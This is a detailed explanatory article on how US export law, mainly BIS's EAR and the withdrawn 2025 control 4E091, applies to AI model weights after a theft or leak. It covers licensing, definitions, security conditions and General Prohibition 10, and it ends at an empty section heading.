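# Export controls on AI model weights after a theft or leak: what the US Commerce Department can do

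## Model weights and how US export law works

Export controls are laws that limit the goods, software and technical knowledge that people and companies may send out of a country. In the United States, several agencies administer them. The State Department controls weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises them through a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

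AI came under this system mainly through controls on computer chips. In January 2025 BIS also wrote a control on model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI model work, but later dropped it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of them, neither of which had been stolen. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the step unprecedented.

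A theft would pose a harder problem. If someone copied a dangerous model's weights and took them abroad, or posted them for anyone to download, could BIS do anything about it, and could it act fast enough to matter? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as the theft of memory-chip secrets or the spread of gun blueprints online.

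### What a weights file is

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large table of numbers. The program sets the model's architecture, which is how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and the developer arrives at them by training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Weights and architecture together make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in a footnote. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, so customers can send questions and get answers without receiving the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

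The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it abroad over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two loses some precision but halves the file size and the transfer time.

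The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Copying a model's weights costs next to nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves customers, notes that a competitor who obtained the weights could reuse them, train them further or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost. The paper says the weights are exposed because developers serve millions of requests from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where the weights stay unchanged for long periods.

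The developer also cannot take back a copy. It can suspend a customer who misuses its online service, or withdraw the service altogether, because every request passes through its own machines. But someone who has the file can run the model without ever contacting the developer. Many of a model's safeguards sit in the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, and an adversary who has the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The holder does need hardware, since running the two-terabyte model at full precision takes at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each.

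### Theft and leak

A developer can lose control of model weights through theft or a leak, and the two call for different treatment. In a theft, someone takes a copy and keeps it. The holder may be a rival company, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and it usually has reasons not to share the weights, so the number of copies stays small. A company wants an advantage over its competitors, and an intelligence service does not want the victim to know about the theft. If investigators identify the holder, the government can try to cut it off from customers, money and chips.

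A leak puts a copy of the weights where the public can download it. Within hours, thousands of people in dozens of countries may have the file. Most would be anonymous, and many would not know they had done anything questionable, so no list of names could cover them all. A theft can also become a leak at any moment if the thief posts the file or loses control of it, so the time the government has to act after a theft depends partly on what the thief does.

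Distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs, belongs to neither group. The imitator gets a model that behaves somewhat like the original but does not get the original's weights.

### Which items the rules cover, and when a licence is necessary

The EAR apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. Under section 734.3 of BIS's *Part 734*, they cover everything located in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content or were produced with US technology or equipment. A model that an American company trained in Virginia therefore keeps its US origin after a thief moves the file to a server overseas. The main exception is for published material. Under section 734.7, the EAR generally do not cover information or software that is available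 to the public without restrictions on further sharing, so a leak, unlike a theft, can put jurisdiction in doubt.

Under BIS's *Part 736*, people may deal freely in items subject to the EAR unless the regulations require a licence. Only a small percentage of exports need one. To find out whether theirs does, exporters work through the questions in BIS's *Part 732*: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it?

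An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. An X where the destination and the reason meet means that the shipment needs a licence, unless a standing exception applies. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the List is classified as EAR99 and can go to most places without a licence.

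The recipient and purpose can change that result, even for EAR99 items. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send items subject to the EAR without a licence. It also restricts certain end uses, including nuclear weapons, missiles and military intelligence, and can notify a single company in writing that a specific transaction now needs a licence. Congress provided for such notices in section 4813 of the U.S. Code's *Chapter 58* (2019), which contains ECRA. BIS can therefore control weights by adding them to the Control List, as it did in January 2025 with the code 4E091, or by naming a recipient, an end use or an exporter without changing that list.

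### Who must obey

The first duties fall on the exporter, which classifies the item, checks the destination and the customer, applies for a licence if necessary, keeps records and clears the shipment through customs. Duties continue after the item crosses the border. In a March 2024 joint note, quoted in Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions*, the Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments wrote that "the law follows the goods." ECRA, in section 4812 of the U.S. Code, directs the President to control exports, reexports and transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons".

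General Prohibition 10, the last of ten basic bans in the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use, transport or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and BIS infers such awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. As written, the prohibition covers a cloud company that knowingly hosts unlawfully exported weights and a customer who knowingly runs them. But it depends on a separate violation. If nobody needed a licence to send the weights to that country and recipient, sending them broke no licensing rule and the prohibition does not apply, even if taking them was plainly theft under other laws.

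The system depends on exporters who want to trade lawfully. The core of the rules "concerns exports from the United States", according to BIS's *Part 730*, and nearly every step comes before the goods leave. At that point one known company still holds the item, has a business to lose and can comply by not exporting it. Section 4812 applies controls regardless of the kind of transaction, which is wide enough to cover theft, but the examples Congress chose all involve an owner deciding to hand something over. They are purchase orders, voluntary decisions, inter-company arrangements, marketing efforts and joint ventures. A thief won't apply for a licence, so the requirement can do little more than add an export charge to his other crimes.

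### The definitions

Whether a theft or leak of weights violates the EAR depends on a few defined terms. BIS wrote the current versions of most of them in a final rule in the Federal Register (2016), years before people considered controlling model weights. The table summarizes the definitions now in force, and the last column gives examples of how they apply to a weights file.

| Term | Section | Meaning | Example |
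|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 734.13 | Sending, taking or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner | An intruder abroad copies the file from a data centre in Texas |
| Deemed export | 734.13 | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States; this counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | An engineer in California gives the file to a colleague on a work visa |
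| Reexport | 734.14 | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology or source code abroad to a national of a third country | The thief sells the file to a buyer in a second foreign country |
| Transfer (in-country) | 734.16 | Changing the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country | The thief hands the file to a ministry at home |
| Release | 734.15 | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with a foreign person in speech or writing | A foreign employee opens the file and examines it |
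| Technology | 772.1 | Information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item | Probably the weights themselves |

The last row is marked "probably" because it is disputed whether model weights count as technology under the export rules. The definition of technology covers information in any form and lists "models" among its examples, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, when it cannot have meant today's kind of AI model. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights the technology item itself. The alternative is to treat a weights file as object code, the form of a program that machines run and people cannot read. Section 734.13 leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule.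 If weights are object code, an employee could give them to a foreign colleague in California without exporting anything, but sending the same file to Toronto would still be an export. The dispute therefore matters much more for insiders in the United States than for a theft from abroad.

Section 734.15 comes closest to describing what a hacker does. It covers any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", including through the use of access information such as passwords and decryption keys. Anyone who does this needs the same authorisation as an exporter. An intruder who unlocks weights with a stolen key therefore needs a licence if exporting weights of that kind to his country requires one.

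Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts the data end to end to a sufficient standard and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. Developers can therefore move weights encrypted this way between foreign data centres without a licence.

### Three questions for each case

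A measure may address the developer, the holder of the copy, or everyone who does business with the holder. Its effect depends less on its wording than on the leverage the United States has over whoever it addresses, which may come from an office in New York, a bank account, a need for American chips or a wish to travel. The United States may have no such leverage over a foreign intelligence service.

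The second question is how long the government took to put a measure into legal force, counting from the escape or from the day officials learned of it. Congress wrote in ECRA's statement of policy that enforcement requires the ability to "swiftly interdict unapproved transfers". Customs officers can stop a crate at a port after a phone call, but they would have had 27 minutes to stop the two-terabyte file. A measure that takes effect weeks later comes too late to prevent the copying, though it may still do some good if the holder needs months to find chips and build a service around the model.

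Section 4813 gives the Commerce Secretary sixteen powers, including keeping the control list, revoking licences, and inspecting, detaining or seizing items "in any form". None expressly lets the Secretary make someone abroad delete a copy they already hold. The last power allows any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, but BIS officials who work overseas must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. BIS will therefore usually leave a stolen copy where it is and try to make it harder to run, sell or improve. This may achieve little after a leak, because anyone who has downloaded the model can become a foreign source of it, and Congress accepted in the same statement of policy that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources.

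## The January 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to the Commerce Control List under a new code, 4E091. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the result as the first export controls on AI models.

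Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 to meet its main security conditions. BIS dropped the rule before either deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the agency told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due on 15 May. No developer ever had to seek a licence under 4E091, so the rule's text is the only evidence of what the control would have done.

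### What the code covered

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Operations are the calculations performed in the initial training and all later training, including fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular job. Collecting and cleaning data does not count.

A technical note to the entry explains how to count operations, using a very simple network. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a piece of data passes forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many calculations. That makes six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data takes 6 × N × D operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about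 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model would be tokens (words or fragments of words).

The rule also counted some of the computing behind training data generated by other models. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that the other model had used to generate the data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. The provision therefore covered some distillation. A small model that learned mainly from the outputs of a closed model already over the threshold would be over the threshold too, however little computing its own training took.

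### The threshold in chips and days

The EAR measure a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The rule's strictest chip controls began at a TPP of 4,800. A chip at that level, working with 16-bit numbers, can perform 4,800 ÷ 16 = 300 trillion operations per second.

No training run achieves the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If chips achieve 40 per cent of it, or 120 trillion operations per second, each performs about 1.04 × 10^19 operations a day, and 10^26 operations take about 9.6 million chip-days. A developer could perform that many in about 96 days with 100,000 such chips, or in about 193 days with 50,000. With 100,000 chips three times as powerful, it would take about 32 days.

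A thief avoids all of this and needs only enough chips to run the finished model. BIS used the same contrast to justify the control, arguing that hostile governments and groups could not train comparable weights without thousands of advanced chips, so keeping the finished weights from them was worthwhile.

### Exclusions for open-weight models

4E091 did not cover published weights, and BIS knew of no open-weight model at the time that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most capable published model on a range of common benchmarks. This second exclusion tied the threshold to the progress of open-weight models.

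If a company had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer have been controlled. This threshold could rise as better open-weight models appeared, but later gains in training efficiency would not lower it. A developer could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert the weights of a closed model when a better model was free to download.

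Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models were also outside the control unless the extra training was very large. The limit in the entry was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, and BIS never corrected the inconsistency. Either amount is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. On the assumptions above, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for 24 days.

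These exclusions work poorly for leaked weights. The entry used the general definition of "published" in section 734.7 and did not specify who had to do the publishing. If a thief's upload met that definition, the leaked weights would no longer have been controlled under 4E091. They might also have become the new benchmark for the second exclusion, which would have removed the control on every weaker closed model as well. BIS was aware of the difference between leaks and deliberate releases, because its security guidelines for data centres exempted only "intentional publication" of weights, but it did not include the word "intentional" in the entry.

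### Who needed a licence

New section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to export or reexport 4E091 weights to any country, including allies, or to transfer them within a foreign country. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed the requirement for companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. If a company had a parent, the parent's headquarters also had to be in one of these places.

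| Headquarters of the company receiving the weights | Where it would keep them | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States or one of the 18 | Anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo | No licence, if the facility met the security conditions |
| United States or one of the 18 | Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | Licence needed; BIS would presume denial |
| Anywhere else | Any country outside the United States | Licence needed; BIS would presume denial |

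An American developer could therefore keep its weights in a secure data centre in Brazil without a licence, but it needed a licence to give them to a Brazilian company and would probably not get one. A company from the favoured group that could not meet the security conditions could still apply for a licence, and BIS planned to approve such applications for the 19 listed destinations unless it had a reason to refuse.

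The rule did not require a licence for deemed exports to foreign nationals who were permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the 19 places. A Chinese engineer employed by a Californian developer, for example, could keep working with its weights.

BIS imposed no new restrictions on customers who only used a model online, whether through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It wanted people around the world to be able to use advanced models while the model files stayed in a small number of secure places.

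### Security conditions on stored weights

The conditions came from BIS's guidelines for "validated end users", the data-centre operators it approves in advance to receive chips. Three paragraphs of those guidelines also applied to any facility that held 4E091 weights under the licence exception.

The first requirements set a security baseline for the facility. It had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The operator had to give weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The physical requirements included a ban on windows in the server area and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

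The second paragraph dealt with AI systems. Operators had to keep weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to log how people used the model. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, decide how fast it needed to send out data to do its job, and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less at that rate, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

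At about 127 kilobytes per second, the two-terabyte file would take six months to copy instead of 27 minutes. A working cap would not stop a patient intruder, but it would give the operator months to detect a theft that would otherwise be over before anyone noticed.

The third paragraph required operators to vet everyone with access and run a programme to detect insider threats. They had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also had to do extra checks on people who had worked for private companies based in those places.

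### Models trained abroad, and the warning to cloud providers

A foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some items made abroad with US technology or equipment. BIS wrote one for model weights in section 734.9(l). The rule treated a data centre as a plant and the advanced chips inside as its major components. If the chips were subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights produced with them were too, wherever the data centre was and whoever owned it. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a model above the threshold on American chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Riyadh, or to transfer them to another company in Abu Dhabi.

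Under a note to the section, such a model stayed controlled even if someone later fine-tuned it or quantised it (stored each parameter in fewer bits). BIS added in its introduction that this applied even if the later work was done on uncontrolled chips.

The rule also addressed foreign companies that train models inside the United States. A foreign company's American subsidiary could rent chips from an American cloud provider, train a model without anything leaving the country, and then send the weights to its parent. BIS already published a list of "red flags", signs that a customer may be planning a violation, and it added a twenty-eighth for cloud providers. This one applied when a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a company with headquarters, or a parent, outside the 19 places. The provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence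 or tell the customer to apply. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting an unlawful export.

This warning was about training. A provider that rented chips to someone running an already trained model of doubtful origin would have had to consult the EAR's general rules, mainly General Prohibition 10.

### BIS's reasons

Based on assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security, BIS said that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The models could also support cyberattacks, improve military and intelligence work, and make mass surveillance easier. BIS also noted that access to the weights makes a model's safeguards easier to remove.

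The control singled out weights because the rest of a model is comparatively easy to obtain. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competent team can reverse-engineer much of the supporting code, but neither produces anything useful without the weights.

BIS cited theft throughout its argument for the control. It wrote that any export of an advanced model raised the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls of its own. Chips were already leaking to China through foreign subsidiaries, and weights posed a greater risk because, once stolen, they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". A terrorist group that obtained one copy could use all of the model's capabilities permanently. BIS doubted that anyone could stop weights from spreading further after even one leak, and concluded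 that it had to examine each transfer before it happened.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations partly because it thought a control on smaller models would achieve nothing. Companies had already stored those models' weights in many countries, and foreign developers had comparable models. Government experts also expected the next generation, trained with around 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

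### Objections to the control

National Law Review reports that many in the US technology industry had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm American companies. BIS responded by narrowing it. The four-month delay gave companies time to prepare and comment, the licence exception let American developers serve foreign customers from data centres abroad, and the threshold excluded most models. BIS estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add about 800 submissions to its paperwork. The burden from the weight controls alone would have been light, because few companies had trained a closed model above the threshold. The limits on chip sales had the greater commercial cost.

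The list of 18 was a problem for allies because it included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal and Austria were among those left out. A company in Berlin could receive controlled weights without a licence, while a company in Warsaw would need one and could expect to be refused. BIS said it had chosen places where the government took steps against diversion and where companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. A country left off the list could get a larger chip quota if its government gave the United States security assurances, but the rule offered no similar route for weights. Companies in those countries could still use the models online.

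The number of training operations is also a rough guide to danger. BIS defended it as a reasonable proxy for performance, citing research that models generally improve with more computing, and said it would consider better measures. But its examples of dangerous models included one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a specialised model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case 4E091 would not have applied to its weights if they were stolen.

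The exemption for publication is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer that could not lawfully send its weights to a company in Warsaw could post them on the internet, where that company could download them. BIS replied that open-weight models were less powerful at the time than the best closed ones, and that their benefits to researchers, small businesses and people working on defences against AI misuse outweighed the risks. It promised to keep monitoring the situation. Its judgement was about the models of January 2025, and BIS would have needed to revisit it with each stronger release.

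### How the rule would have worked in a theft

Suppose the whole rule, including its security conditions, had been in force when an intruder abroad copied the weights of an American model above the threshold.

The weights' protection before a theft would have depended on where they were held. The rule's security conditions applied to copies that a developer had sent abroad under the licence exception, and to data centres in the validated end-user programme. An intruder at either kind of facility would have faced the dedicated machines, the logs and the cap on outgoing data. But storing weights in Virginia was not an export, so a developer that did so outside the programme had no security duties under the rule for those weights. It could have chosen to apply the same standard everywhere, but if it did not, the original weights could have been less secure than the copy in Brazil.

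The rule would also have settled whether the stolen file was technology or object code, because BIS classed 4E091 as technology, which is what the E stands for. The licence requirement, which applied to every destination, matters more for a theft from abroad. With 4E091 in force, copying the file to a server in almost any country would have been an export violation.

Later dealings would then have been unlawful too. The thief would have needed a licence to sell the weights to a buyer in another country or to pass them to a ministry at home. General Prohibition 10 would have applied because there had been a violation, so cloud companies and banks that knowingly dealt with the file would also have been breaking US law. Altering the model would not have freed the thief from the control, because extra training only adds to the count of operations and compressing the file does not reduce it. Even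 a new model distilled from the stolen one could have fallen under the code, provided that it was subject to the EAR, for instance because the thief trained it on American chips.

All this would have applied at once, with no new decision by BIS. BIS had spent about a year studying the question with other departments before it issued the rule. An agency that started that work after a theft would be far too late to affect the first sale. ECRA let BIS skip the usual notice and comment period, so the rule took effect on the day BIS announced it.

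The prohibitions would have given a foreign cloud company that buys American chips good reason to refuse to serve the thief, but an intelligence service running the model on its own machines could have ignored them.

The rule had no procedure for recalling stolen or leaked weights, ordering a holder to delete them or freezing their use. Its enforcement paragraph let BIS revoke a data centre's approved status, refuse it chips or licences, and seek penalties. These measures punish a data centre for carelessness but do not stop a thief from using the copy. The only emergency procedure the rule mentions is the emergency licence, which helps exporters who need to ship something quickly. These omissions follow from BIS's argument for a worldwide licence requirement, which was that it did not expect to contain weights once they had escaped. A licence therefore had to be required before the transfer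 took place.

BIS might not have heard about the theft promptly. The rule contained only one express duty to report a theft, which covered chips stolen in transit and allowed 30 days. That duty is in paragraph 16 of the guidelines reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule. Approved data centres also had to tell BIS if they had failed to meet a requirement, but the rule set no deadline for this. A developer whose weights were stolen from its own building in the United States did not have to tell BIS.

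## The withdrawal of the control and the rules that cover stolen weights now

BIS withdrew the control on model weights in two steps, 18 months apart. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement rule later. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, gave the order not to enforce the old rule in the meantime, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump.

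BIS gave two main reasons for withdrawing the rule. It said that the rule "stifled American innovation", in a press release quoted by Harvard Law Review. It also said that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", in a passage quoted by the research company Kharon. These objections concern the rule's effect on trade and allies, and do not address the argument BIS had made four months earlier, that a licence had to come first because nobody could contain weights once they had leaked.

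The announcement did not change the regulations. Entry 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear during that period whether some parts of the rule still applied. A thief who copied a model above the threshold to a foreign server in March 2026 would have broken a regulation that BIS had told its officials not to enforce.

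The second step came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), at 91 FR 74970. Most of the rule concerns chips in foreign data centres. Gayed (2026) lists the deletions in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS removed 4E091 and its licence requirement, the foreign direct product rule for weights, the red flag for cloud providers and the definition of "model weights". It also removed the licence exception and the data-centre approval programme, and with them the security conditions on stored weights. The control had existed for 22 months, and BIS had never enforced it.

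In its summary of the November rule, BIS says the deletion formally completes what it announced in May 2025 and gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and does not mention weights. Officials listed "algorithmic theft" among the things a hostile state could do with advanced AI, but their remedy was to restrict access to computing power.

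### Why unpublished weights are probably EAR99

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirmed that technology subject to those regulations but not described on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. The List no longer has an entry for model weights, so the unpublished weights of even the most capable American model are probably EAR99, the same class as most consumer goods.

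The old dispute over whether weights are technology or object code makes little difference here, because unlisted software is also EAR99. The more serious question is whether another entry on the List covers a particular model. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information controlled by the EAR or the State Department's arms rules. If a developer had trained a model on restricted missile designs and the model could reproduce them, the government could argue that exporting the weights also exports the designs.

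That argument is weaker for a general model trained mostly on public text, since the EAR generally do not apply to published information. BIS has also long held that potential access to technology is not a release of it, so technology is not released merely because a model could describe it if asked.

Specialised models are harder to classify. Entry 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning certain tools for breaking into computers. It probably doesn't cover a general model that writes such tools well, but it might cover a version trained specifically for hacking. The developer can ask BIS for a formal classification, and would do better to ask before a theft.

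### When an EAR99 file still needs a licence

EAR99 items need a licence for some destinations, recipients and uses. Part 746 of the EAR contains the embargoes on particular places, and Part 744 contains controls that depend on who will receive an item or what they will do with it. The table shows how the main rules apply to a weights file classified as EAR99.

| Where the file is going | Licence needed? | Rule |
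|---|---|---|
| An ordinary company in most countries, including China | No | No entry on the Commerce Control List |
| Cuba, North Korea or the Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine that the embargo names | Yes | Part 746 |
| Iran | Yes, mainly from the Treasury Department | Treasury sanctions, which part 746 backs up |
| A military-intelligence body of China, Russia, Venezuela or several other countries | Yes, if the sender knows | Section 744.22 |
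| Other military users in Russia or Belarus | Yes, if the sender knows | Section 744.21 |
| Other military users in China | Usually not, because the rule for China covers only listed items | Section 744.21 |
| Anyone who will use it for chemical or biological weapons | Yes, if the sender knows | Section 744.4 |
| A nuclear weapons or missile programme in most countries of concern | Yes, if the sender knows | Sections 744.2 and 744.3 |
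| A company on the Entity List | Usually | Section 744.11 |

China is under a US arms embargo, which matters a great deal for advanced chips, but the US has no general embargo on trade with China. A Chinese software company can normally receive EAR99 technology without a licence.

Section 744.22, the control most likely to apply to state espionage, defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. This definition covers Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, but it less easily covers a civilian agency such as China's Ministry of State Security, which might want the weights just as much. For a civilian agency, the government would need another ground, such as an Entity List entry or evidence that the agency meant to pass the model to the armed forces.

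BIS has already applied part 744 to chips used to train AI models. In a policy statement issued alongside the May 2025 announcement, it warned that exporting these chips could require a licence if the exporter knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same reasoning should apply to finished weights, which are closer to the military use than chips are. But the rule applies only if someone knows about that use at the time of the transfer, and the use may not be discovered until much later.

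BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but a letter to the developer does not directly bind someone who steals the weights.

### The thief

A hacker who copies weights from Texas to a server abroad has exported them, since the definition of an export does not require the owner's consent. In the 2016 rule, BIS explained that a person who hacks into a technology database and transfers the contents to himself or someone else is the one who causes the release, and it adopted section 734.15(b) to make this clear.

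That section also closes a possible loophole for encrypted files. A thief who encrypts the weights, sends them to Brazil and uses the key to open the file there causes a release to himself, even if he claims that sending the encrypted file was not an export.

The copying is therefore an export, but it violates the EAR only if an ordinary exporter would have needed a licence for it. A criminal gang that copies EAR99 weights to a server in Romania, planning to sell them to a software company there, has probably committed serious crimes under computer-intrusion and trade-secret law but has probably not violated the EAR. The gang would violate the EAR if it sent the same file to North Korea.

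A Chinese company that steals the weights to improve its own shopping assistant is in much the same position as the gang in Romania, unless the company is on the Entity List or knows the file is also going to a prohibited user. A Chinese military-intelligence unit that takes the weights for itself needs a licence under section 744.22. The rules differ for these thieves even though they might all use the same method and take the same file.

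The withdrawal of 4E091 also made cases harder to prove. BIS wrote in 2016 that section 734.15(b) has no knowledge requirement, so a hacker can be liable even if he does not realise he is taking controlled technology. With 4E091 in force, investigators would have needed to show little more than what the file was and where it went. Under the part 744 controls, they must usually also show what the thief knew about the eventual user or use, which may require his messages, his contracts or a cooperating witness.

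A thief can also delay the export. BIS does not treat a shipment between US states as an export, so moving the stolen file from Texas to a rented server in Oregon does not count as one. If investigators find the copy there, they have a chance to act while it is still within reach of an American court.

### The company that lost the weights

If a hacker steals model weights, the developer is not the exporter. BIS compared this to a physical shipment, where the person who first exports an item does not cause someone else's later reexport of it. Similarly, a company that puts technology in a database does not cause a stranger to take it out.

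The developer is liable, however, if it conspired with the intruder or stored the weights somewhere knowing that he would unlawfully release them. Section 734.19 applies a similar rule to passwords and decryption keys. An employee who gives a contractor a login, knowing that the contractor will use it to send the weights to a prohibited military user, needs the same authorisation that sending the weights would require.

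A company with careless security can still be what BIS called the "unwitting victim" of a hack. As under the deleted rule, a developer that stores its weights in the United States has no general duty under the EAR to guard them to a particular standard or to report their theft. Contracts, other regulators or state laws may impose such duties.

### General Prohibition 10 and Huawei's chips

People who had no part in the theft may still deal with the file. General Prohibition 10 is the main rule for them, and a breach of it has four elements:

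1. The item is subject to the EAR. EAR99 items count.
2. Someone has violated the EAR, ECRA, or a licence or order under them in connection with the item, or is about to do so or intends to.
3. The person now dealing with the item knows this, or knows that it is highly probable.
4. The person goes ahead with a listed activity, such as buying, storing or using the item.

No licence exception excuses a breach. Someone who discovers they have an item involved in a breach can ask BIS's enforcement office for permission to deal with it.

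BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese chips the same day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the guidance showed how far the prohibition can extend. It named three of Huawei's Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. Huawei is a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, and its Ascend chips compete with the American chips that Chinese AI developers cannot freely buy.

The chips are neither American nor made in the United States, so BIS relied on foreign direct product rules for the first element. It judged that the finished chips were probably subject to the EAR because chip designers and factories use software and machines based on American technology.

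For the second element, BIS looked at how such chips are made. A designer sends production technology to a factory, which sends finished chips back. If either step needed a licence and nobody had one, a violation occurred before any customer bought a chip. BIS considered this likely for the whole class of chips. It advised companies to ask their suppliers to confirm that both steps had the necessary authorisation.

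The guidance helped establish the third element, because a company that had read it, or had deliberately avoided reading it, could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. Buying or repairing an Ascend chip, or running a model on one, could then satisfy the fourth. BIS made an allowance for people who obtained a chip only for technical analysis, such as taking it apart to learn what it could do.

BIS first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that statement with a milder warning about the risks of using them. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who carried out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. Huawei kept selling the chips in China. The guidance had more force for a bank or data-centre company with American business to lose. BIS did not need a new regulation to issue it.

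### Applying the prohibition to an EAR99 file

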